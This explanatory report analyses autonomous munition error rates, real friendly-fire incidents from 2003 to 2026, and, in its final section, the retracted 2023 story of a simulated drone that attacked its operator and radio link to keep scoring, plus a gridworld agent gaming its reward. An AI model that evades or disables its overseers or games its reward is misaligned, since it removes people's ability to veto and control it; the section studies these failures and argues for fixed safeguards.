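*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) had already described a larger confusion matrix that gives each kind of object its own error rate. Analysts can use it to estimate harm to civilian vehicles, for example, separately from attacks on harmless clutter. A single average f may predict the total number of wasted weapons quite well, but it hides this difference.

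### Changing the threshold in flight

The examples so far keep the threshold constant. Kish and colleagues also calculated the best way to vary it, and found that the threshold should start strict and loosen during the flight.

A false attack early in the flight wastes more of the search, in which the weapon might have found its target, than one near the end. Without a cap on false attacks, the best detection rate reaches 1 shortly before the flight ends. The false-attack rate is then also 1, so the weapon would attack whatever object it met next. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. With a tighter cap on false attacks, the schedule flattens and comes close to a constant threshold.

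In the example with one target and 25 expected false targets, the varying threshold was at most 3.4% better than the best constant one, and the authors doubt that this small gain always justifies the added complexity.

A stronger objection to a last-minute gamble is that the optimum treats an unused weapon as worthless and penalises a false attack only through the loss of the weapon and any cap a planner has set. If the false targets include friendly forces or civilians, the gamble is hard to defend. There is also less reason to gamble with a reusable weapon, which keeps its value if it attacks nothing. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes the Harpy as able to return to base if it finds no radar.

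### Limiting the search area

Varying the threshold matters much more when planners know roughly where the target is. Kish and colleagues model a weapon that starts at the most likely point and searches outwards. Kish gives distances for the same example in kilometres. The target is usually within about one kilometre of that point, but the weapon searches out to five. The search area contains nearly 400 false targets, or five per square kilometre.

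With a constant threshold and no cap on false attacks, the weapon hits its target 61.5% of the time and a false target 38.5% of the time. Capping false attacks at 20% cuts hits to 5.7%. Meeting the cap requires an extremely strict threshold because the weapon spends most of its flight over ground where the target almost certainly isn't, and it could attack any false target there by mistake.

The best varying schedule avoids this by switching the sensor off beyond a certain distance. Kish and colleagues conclude that the optimisation is in effect a way of learning how far out to search. Planners could achieve much the same by searching a smaller circle. With a radius of one kilometre instead of five, a constant threshold and the same 20% cap, the researchers' formulas give about 55% hits.

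A smaller search area gave a tenfold improvement, compared with 3.4% from fine control of the threshold in the earlier example. This strongly supports the limits on place and time that Bode and Watts recommend. It also points to a drawback of the Harpy's selling point, because a weapon launched before the target's location is known has to search a larger area, which usually contains more false targets.

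### Weapons that check each other

Another way to reduce false attacks is to require a second weapon to confirm the first one's classification. If each weapon accepts 10% of false targets and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. But requiring confirmation also means that more real targets are missed. If each weapon recognises 80% of real targets, both will recognise only 64%.

Jacques simulated two weapons that followed the same path in search of a single target. Without confirmation, a weapon attacked as soon as it classed an object as a target. With confirmation, both attacked if they agreed that an object was a target, and otherwise both flew on. The table gives the chance of destroying the target when each warhead had an 80% or a 50% chance of killing what it hit. The left-hand column is the number of false targets a weapon would wrongly class as real per square kilometre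 searched, if it could keep flying after each mistake.

| False targets accepted per sq km | 80% warhead, alone | 80% warhead, confirmed | 50% warhead, alone | 50% warhead, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 72.3% | 70.3% | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| 0.01 | 61.3% | 67.4% | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 20.4% | 48.5% | 14.3% | 37.5% |

Confirmation makes the weapons slightly less effective when false targets are rare and warheads are powerful, because the lost detections outweigh the prevented mistakes. It helps greatly as false targets become more common. With the weaker warhead, it helps even when false targets are rarest, partly because it sends both weapons against the target.

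In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) found a similar pattern with a group of weapons searching for several targets. With no false targets, the weapons killed an average of 2.07 targets per run when they worked alone and 1.89 when they confirmed each other's classifications. Results varied widely between runs, so this small difference could be due to chance. At the highest false-target rate, weapons working alone killed 1.39 targets and made 3.72 false attacks per run. With confirmation, they killed 1.78 targets and made 0.41 false attacks.

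Dunkel also tested weapons that could join an attack on any object one of them had reported as a target, without checking the report. A single mistake could then draw in several weapons, and the approach did not work. At the highest false-target rate, the best settings that Dunkel's optimisation found for this group made it attack nothing.

There is reason to be cautious about the figures for targets killed. In Dunkel's first experiments, weapons using either kind of cooperation killed no more targets than weapons working alone, and sometimes fewer. Dunkel then changed both the weapons' decision rules and the measures he optimised, "in an attempt to achieve more desirable results". The evidence that confirmation reduces false attacks is stronger, because it did so in both sets of experiments. The simulation also gave every weapon perfect communications and used only stationary targets.

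Confirmation by a second weapon depends above all on the weapons making different mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target, which a weapon accepts 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% overall in his mixture. If one weapon has accepted an unknown false target, the object is probably one of the more confusing kinds, so a second weapon accepts it 14.5% of the time. If the first weapon rejected it, the second accepts it 9.5% of the time. Both weapons therefore accept 1.45% of false targets, rather than the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent.

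That is a mild case, since the two weapons' errors are linked only by the kind of object. Jacques expects much stronger links when weapons follow the same path in the same direction, and recommends different angles of approach. But his own confirmation results assume independent errors on a shared path, so they probably overstate how well the method works. In SEAD, two munitions with the same emitter library would both recognise a friendly radar as a target if its type is on the target list, so the second would confirm the first one's mistake.

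### How far the assumptions hold

The AFIT studies are not independent. Jacques or Pachter supervised the theses by Dunkel, Schulz, Kish and Rosario, and the studies share one mathematical framework. Their agreement shows that the calculations are consistent, but not that the assumptions hold in war.

The number of false targets is the input that planners are least likely to know. Rosario argues that intelligence on the enemy's forces can supply it, but this contains less information about civilian emitters or harmless objects that resemble a target. Jacques adds that the number depends on the target and the terrain. A search for a Scud missile launcher in a desert should produce far fewer mistakes than a search for a command van near a motorway junction.

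Underestimating the number of false targets can push false attacks well above the cap. Suppose that planners expect 25 false targets and choose d = 0.563 to keep false attacks at 20% of flights, but the area contains 50. By Kish and colleagues' formulas, the weapon then attacks a false target on about 35% of flights. If the area contains only half as many as expected, the figure is about 11%. Rosario therefore advises planners to overestimate when they are unsure, which keeps false attacks below the cap, though the weapon also hits fewer real targets. He also suggests that commanders could require a minimum ratio of c to N, such as 4. The worked example above has that ratio, and without a cap its weapon still attacks a false target on almost a third of flights, so a sensible minimum would probably have to be higher.

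Deception increases the chance of attacking the wrong target. In the basic model, false targets are scattered at random and have a fixed error rate, but Schulz expects enemies to place decoys among real vehicles to confuse such weapons. A decoy that perfectly matches the stored description has the same effect as the matching friendly radars above, so an average of two such decoys would cut hits from 53.5% to about 31%. Schulz concludes that confirmation by other weapons can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them.

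The model also assumes that one mistake does not make another more likely. But errors may cluster, for example where a common local radar resembles a target. If f is zero in half of all areas and about 5% in the other half, the average is still 2.5%. With the threshold from the worked example, the share of flights ending in a false attack then falls from 32% to about 26% overall, but it is 51% in the bad areas and zero elsewhere. A commander who sends 20 weapons into a bad area should expect about ten false attacks.

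In Kish and colleagues' model, the weapon passes over each place once, but a loitering munition such as the Harpy may circle for hours and receive the same signals repeatedly. Each repetition gives it another chance to recognise an enemy radar, but also to accept a false target it had previously rejected. New emitters may also switch on while it circles. N therefore grows with time as well as with area.

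Finally, d and f must be the same in use as in testing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common practice of splitting one data set at random, training a classifier on one part and testing it on the other. Both parts come from the same conditions, so the test can miss errors that appear only in new conditions. If f rose from 2.5% to 5% in an unfamiliar area while d stayed at 0.723, the weapon in the worked example would attack false targets on about half its flights.

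## What have real friendly-fire cases shown?

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates used in such formulas, but inquiries into friendly fire show which steps go wrong. The best-documented cases come from the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In less than two weeks, US Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and a US fighter disabled a Patriot radar.

Only the attack on the radar involved a SEAD weapon hitting the wrong emitter. In the two shoot-downs, a ground battery attacked an aircraft, but the recognition problem was similar. Patriot's software compares the objects its radar detects with stored descriptions of threats, including anti-radiation missiles, much as a radar-hunting munition compares pulses with its emitter library.

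According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They were not assigned to fight aircraft. They fired on the two aircraft after classifying one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

### The Tornado classed as an anti-radiation missile

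In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado bombers were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the second aircraft. Before take-off, the ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted part of its IFF, and found it working. On the way back, the navigator checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot then began descending towards the base at the published speed and height.

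Nearby, the crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had intercepted one the day before and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, the objects a radar is following, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF question and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed both men aboard.

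The inquiry found that the software's criteria were much too loose. The designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria covered a wide range of flight paths. According to the inquiry, criteria based on the known threat from Iraq would have been much tighter. This is another form of the threshold problem, because a description broad enough to catch every possible missile will also fit some friendly aircraft.

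The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. It found no firm evidence that the Tornado had replied to any IFF query during the mission, and thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the equipment. Some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

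Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But the codes would have made no difference if a power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

The battery was also short of communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also suspected their isolation had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The shortage may therefore have weakened both the IFF check and the crew's ability to recognise friendly aircraft without it, although these safeguards seem independent.

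The crew acted within the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but it had not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct, because an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

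Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues that accidents like this can happen even when no component fails. The Tornado's IFF probably did fail, but the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, the aircraft followed its route and the crew followed their rules. More reliable parts would therefore have removed only some of the danger.

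In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and prominent critic of Patriot, disputed parts of the official account. He inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off, which would leave no reliable record of what the crew saw or whether they had properly questioned the Tornado. The ministry's summary mentions the aircraft's recorder, its wreckage and witness statements, but no recording from the battery. However, it states that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout the engagement.

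Postol also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound. The summary's only explanation is that the criteria were "very broad". According to Postol, the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the HARM, which belonged to the Americans.

### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

A HARM did hit a Patriot battery a few days later, after the battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 near Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired the missile, which wrecked the radar but did not injure the crew, according to the website Trench Art. FlightGlobal dates the attack to 25 March, while Trench Art puts it a day after the loss of the Tornado.

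The Defense Science Board reports that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy one. The people at the battery mistook the attack for Iraqi mortar fire, according to Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the unit.

The error came before launch, and the missile appears to have worked as intended, since it homed on the radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Iraq had no Patriots, so correctly identifying the type of radar would also have shown that it was friendly. None of these accounts includes what the F-16's receiver showed the pilot about the signal. He seems to have judged the radar hostile because it locked on to his aircraft, as an enemy radar would.

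An autonomous munition that attacked only listed radar types might have done better here, because it would not have reacted to a perceived threat. If its emitter library had listed only Iraqi radars, it would have attacked the Patriot only if it misclassified the Patriot's signal as Iraqi.

Trench Art draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war to describe the episode as part of a brief "civil war" between pilots and missile crews. Many pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi missile, and several had to manoeuvre hard or make urgent radio calls to get a battery to release its lock. One F-16 pilot said, "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis." But the Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired did not know the radar was American, and other pilots' remarks do not show otherwise.

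Even if the attack was an honest mistake, the batteries' errors may have made it more likely. Every false lock gave pilots another reason to treat an unexplained radar as hostile. The simple model of false attacks leaves out the possibility that one mistake can lead to another.

### The F/A-18 classed as a ballistic missile

On 2 April, after the Tornado's loss, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Trench Art reports that White had detected the attack and tried to evade it, and that his wingman survived.

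Hawley, who studied the two shoot-downs for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the battery had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. This mistake is harder to understand than the one over Kuwait, since a ballistic missile flies in a high arc and is much faster than a fighter. Less is public about what happened at this battery, including whether the jet's IFF was working.

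Riggs told the American broadcaster CBS that Patriot crews had already been seeing false tracks that the system labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Some corresponded to nothing, and others were friendly aircraft. On one occasion, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Riggs's account shows that crews had met the same misclassification elsewhere, but it does not establish that a false track led to White's death.

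According to Hawley, a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the findings were not included in operator training. Many users continued to believe that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile.

Trench Art reports that after White's death, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launch modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF. Unencrypted IFF gave batteries another way to recognise a friendly aircraft, if they had loaded the codes.

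### Three shortfalls in the air defence system

In August 2003, the Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified. According to the public summary, the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but the task force identified three broad shortfalls.

One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough support to fix it. It recommended fixing the system and adding protections that did not depend on it, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. These corridors protect aircraft based on their position, much like the avoidance zones that planners load into the AARGM. The British inquiry offers some support for this approach, since it found that the Tornado might have taken a different route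 if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were and which way they could fire.

The shared air picture was also weak. The task force found that the communication links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships, and the means of matching tracks from their different sensors, were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these units routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A battery could be "very much alone", and some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

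The remaining shortfall was in how people operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

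Giving operators more control would not have been enough, because the crew that fired on the Tornado already had the authority to hold fire. Hawley quotes the US Army's inquiry, which judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Crews had practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Hawley blames these training and staffing decisions, and years of adding automation without considering its effects on operators, more than the crews.

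The task force still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, almost certainly destroying eight and probably destroying the ninth. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties. A more cautious system would have put some of that protection at risk, which was a particular concern because commanders feared chemical warheads.

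### One sortie in 20,000, two engagements in eleven

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, during the 30 days that the task force examined. Patriot batteries shot down two of these aircraft:

2 / 41,000 ≈ 1 / 20,500

That is about 0.005% of sorties. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

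2 / 11 ≈ 18%

Both figures describe the same two losses. The first is the average risk to aircrews per sortie, and the second is the chance that a randomly chosen US Patriot engagement was a mistake. They differ so much because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles, by about 4,000 to 1 according to the Defense Science Board.

In the terms used for munitions, the false-attack rate was very low but the number of false targets was very large. If f is the chance of a wrong attack per sortie and N is the number of sorties, then fN = 2. In the kind of war the designers had prepared for, with 90 enemy missiles and the same 41,000 sorties, the same error rate would have made friendly fire a much smaller share of engagements, 2 of 92 or about 2%.

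The calculation also shows how accurate a system must be when real targets are rare. With only nine enemy missiles, keeping friendly fire to 1% of engagements would mean cutting the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down from two to about 0.09. That is about one error in 450,000 sorties, a rate 22 times lower than the coalition's.

The figure of one in 20,000 understates the risk to aircraft that flew near a battery, because not every sortie did. If only a tenth of sorties passed within a battery's reach, the rate for those was about one in 2,000. The rate per observation would be much lower, because several batteries might observe one aircraft many times during a flight. The task force estimated that about 60 batteries could have made millions of such observations. If they made two million, the chance of a wrong attack was one in a million per observation. The 18% is the same whether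 the risk is measured per sortie or per observation, because it depends only on the engagements.

Two losses are also too few to measure a rate precisely. If such losses occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. The 18% is similarly uncertain, since one more loss would have made it 25% and one fewer would have made it 10%.

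The 18% figure counts only the errors that ended in a launch, so it also doesn't measure how often Patriot's software was wrong. Riggs reported false missile tracks that the system sometimes corrected by itself, and a person intervened at least once. False alarms therefore probably made up more than 18% of all the missile warnings that crews saw. There is no public count of how many false alarms the crews rejected.

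### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was there to protect, but the cruiser's team mistook them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet, whose crew had been preparing to eject. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

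Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the Navy's investigation, which was released in December 2025. The carrier had launched strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors about it. The ship also lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, for about three hours.

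Several other sources of information were failing too. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg's IFF system had intermittent faults, which sometimes left old information on the screens. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the attack. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

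A new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were flying back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty. Some people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

Unlike a munition, a warship under attack cannot ignore an object classed as "unknown", because an object flying towards the fleet may be a missile. The crew, who were expecting missiles, had to interpret the label.

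After Gettysburg fired its first missile, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who had the power to halt the engagement, did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The ship fired its second missile about a minute after the first. An operator's power to stop an attack is useful only if the warning reaches the right person and that person acts in time.

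The investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information he had, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The British inquiry judged the Patriot crew less harshly, and the evidence supports the difference. The captain's team had several signs that the aircraft were friendly, whereas the Patriot crew had little information beyond a symbol and a missing IFF reply.

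Even so, the captain's misunderstanding began with faulty equipment and poor preparation. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to TWZ, and had not taken part in planning the strikes on Yemen. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other warships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention the IFF or the data link.

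The Gettysburg case closely resembles the loss of the Tornado. In both cases, a friendly aircraft was returning to base, IFF did not identify it as friendly, the shared air picture was incomplete and the people in charge expected missiles. On Gettysburg, human judgement was not an independent check because the captain's understanding of the situation came largely from the faulty systems.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

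On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which was running the American operation, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It added that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time, and that the cause was under investigation.

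That wording suggests a missile battery, but later reports point to a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Rogoway (2026) for TWZ, reported that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The Journal's three sources were familiar with initial reports, which investigators may since have revised.

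The damage fits an attack by a fighter. One F-15E fell with its tail fins missing, and Rogoway thinks the crews' survival is more consistent with small missiles fired from behind than with a large missile fired from the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video that appears to show the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together, though nobody has confirmed it is genuine.

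If the video is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the aircraft, which makes the mistake very hard to explain. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable, but not three. He suggested a ground controller might have misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot, who then saw what he expected to see, but he found even this barely plausible. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF was on.

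Pilots can misidentify an aircraft even when they can see it. Newdick cites a 1994 incident in which two US F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Unlike IFF, visual identification does not need working equipment on the other aircraft, but it can fail when pilots already have expectations about what they will see.

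In June 2026, three men who said they were Iranian pilots told state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports this claim and describes the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. Iran has an obvious interest in taking credit. The claim fits the American statement that Iranian aircraft were attacking, but it does not explain how a pilot could misidentify three F-15Es at close range.

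A Kuwaiti F/A-18 remains the most likely attacker. Writing in June, Naylor (2026) treats its involvement as established, and his sources include current and former US Air Force officials. The official record remains sparse. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes reports from September 2026, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. No final findings appear to be public.

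Another possible case occurred on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of a US F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

These cases show that many of the earlier causes of error remain when a person makes the decision. They do not show whether people make such mistakes more or less often than machines. For Gettysburg and Kuwait, there is no count of the friendly aircraft that operators correctly left alone, so nobody can calculate an error rate to compare with the one from 2003. The 2003 rate also describes software and crews working together.

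### Where each case went wrong

The table separates failures that investigators or reporters have described from steps about which little is known. The Defense Science Board's findings on IFF and the shared picture apply to the war as a whole, so they may not explain the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

| Case | Sensing | Classification | IFF | Shared picture | Rules or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
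| RAF Tornado, 2003 | No fault reported | Descent matched very broad missile criteria | Aircraft's IFF probably failed; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Battery reached headquarters only by radio relay | Rules allowed the shot; crew had about a minute and trusted the system |
| Patriot radar hit by an F-16, 2003 | No fault reported | Pilot took the radar for an enemy one | Little use against a radar on the ground | Pilot reportedly did not know the radar was American | Pilot fired at a radar that had locked on to him |
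| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | False tracks reported at other batteries; no proven link | Classed as a ballistic missile | Poor across the war; role here unclear | Weak across the war; role here unclear | Largely automatic operation; limited crew training |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship's radar coverage reduced; radar aircraft had faults | "Unknown" jets taken for cruise missiles | Intermittent faults that the new shift did not know about | Link 16 degraded; some on the ship thought all aircraft had landed | Captain decided to fire; no order to stop for almost five minutes |
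| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear | Taken for enemy aircraft, reportedly within sight | Unclear whether it was on | Unclear | Reportedly one fighter pilot firing three missiles; reason unknown |

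## Could a weapon trained by rewards turn on its own operator?

In the friendly-fire cases, a person or a machine mistook a friend for an enemy. A widely repeated story from 2023 describes a different danger, in which a drone attacks its own operator because doing so raises its score. The event never happened, but the reasoning behind it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

### The story and its retraction

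Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them. A human operator gave the final approval for each attack and sometimes refused it. Hamilton said that the drone responded in the simulation by attacking this person: "It killed the operator."

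The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying that the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and that the drone responded by destroying the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

Several news outlets reported this as a real test. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* added his correction on 2 June but kept a headline that attributes the story to the Air Force.

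The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever attacked its operator, even in a simulation. The War Zone initially questioned whether press officers at headquarters would have known about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton led a test group. His correction largely removes that doubt, because the reports all relied on his talk.

Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". That is a claim about how machines learn from rewards, and it could be true even though the event is fictional.

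### What the points would encourage

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. If the reward omits something the designers care about, training does not teach the agent to take it into account. Researchers call this omission reward misspecification.

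*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward an agent receives from a hidden "performance function", which measures what its designers want. Training raises the reward, but it improves performance only to the extent that the two match.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns one point for each one it destroys, but the operator forbids attacks on four. If the drone obeys, it earns 6 points. If it blocks the vetoes, and its software treats silence as permission, it can destroy all ten sites and earn 10. The table compares four ways of scoring the same mission.

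| Scoring rule | Obeys the vetoes | Harms the operator first | Cuts the radio link first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per site destroyed | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 5 for harming the operator | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 point per site destroyed and 1 per veto obeyed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 point per site destroyed, but none for the four forbidden sites | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Any penalty above 4 makes harming the operator worse than obeying, but it does not protect the radio link. Designers could penalise cutting the link too, but they would then have to think of every other way to avoid a veto, such as flying out of radio range or attacking before the operator has answered.

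The penalty also has to suit the size of the mission. With 30 sites and 12 vetoes, removing the operator gains the drone 12 points, so a penalty of 5 no longer outweighs the gain. A trained drone would normally repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned points in training, rather than redo this sum in flight. The problem therefore arises if designers set the penalty for small missions and then train the drone on large ones.

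Giving the drone the same points for obeying a veto as for destroying a missile site removes its incentive to silence the operator, but also rewards it for proposing sites that the operator will refuse. If the drone also nominated ten civilian radars and the operator refused them all, its score would rise from 10 to 20 even though it had destroyed no more missile sites. If one attack in five fails, an approved site earns 0.8 points on average, less than the full point for a refused one. The operator would have to reject a stream of bad proposals, and might approve one by mistake.

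The rule in the last row works better. The designers decide in advance which sites the simulated operator will forbid, and they award nothing for destroying those sites whether or not the veto arrives, so the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. This suggests that the drone in Hamilton's story had a badly designed score, since it earned points for attacks its operator had forbidden. But the rule covers only the reasons for refusal that the designers thought to simulate, and a real operator might refuse for another reason, such as an ambulance that has stopped beside the radar.

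If a drone earns points only for attacks that the operator approves, it could earn more by making a forbidden site look acceptable. Leike and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this in a small simulated world, where an agent earned points for tomato plants that appeared to be watered. Stepping onto a square with a bucket made every plant look watered. Both learning programs they tested used the bucket and neglected the plants.

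### What would have to be true

The story could happen only if the weapon had learned its tactics from rewards, and much of the software described earlier did not learn that way. Zuo and colleagues' radar-recognition network learned from example signals. It can misidentify a radar, but its training never rewarded the absence of an operator. Nothing public suggests that the Harpy learned from rewards either, and because it is a fire-and-forget weapon, it has no operator veto to escape.

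The agent also needs actions that can affect the operator. A drone can target its own control station if its software can steer and fire at any location, but not if the software can only choose from a list of missile sites.

Finally, the training simulation must include the operator or the radio link as something the drone can destroy, and destroying it must stop the vetoes. An agent that learns only by trial and error would have to hit one of them by chance, probably many times, before training reinforced the behaviour. If the simulation generates vetoes without including an operator or transmitter, the agent cannot learn to attack them.

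This last condition makes the story less likely but not far-fetched, since a general combat simulator may already model command posts and radio links for other purposes. The condition would also matter less for a drone whose planning software was built on a large language model, which would already have learned from text that operators send orders by radio and might not need to discover this in the simulator.

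### Keeping the trigger out of the learned part

One objection is that a sensible design would not let the learned software control the trigger. A separate program with fixed rules, or a physical switch, can block every attack that lacks a valid approval. The War Zone raised a version of this objection in 2023, asking why the drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces when geographical limits could have made such attacks impossible.

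A barrier like this reverses the incentives in the example. If silence means "no", a drone that cuts its radio link earns nothing, while one that obeys still earns 6. Training would then favour protecting the link. In Hamilton's story, the operator supposedly had the final say, but the approval was not a real barrier because the drone could fire at the operator without permission.

This is a good objection, but it depends on whether the barrier holds. The barrier has to cover every shot, including those at objects the drone never nominated as targets. It also needs information that the learned software cannot distort. If the operator relies on that software for the target's identity and location, a valid approval can still lead to an attack on the wrong object.

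People may also weaken this safeguard deliberately. A weapon that holds fire when its operator doesn't answer will miss chances to attack when jamming cuts its link or a radar transmits only briefly, so commanders have a reason to let it attack without an answer.

Even so, a barrier with a few fixed rules is much easier to check than a neural network. Engineers can test what happens when the link fails, when a message arrives late or when the position data are wrong. They would still have to study the neural network, since US policy requires an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour.

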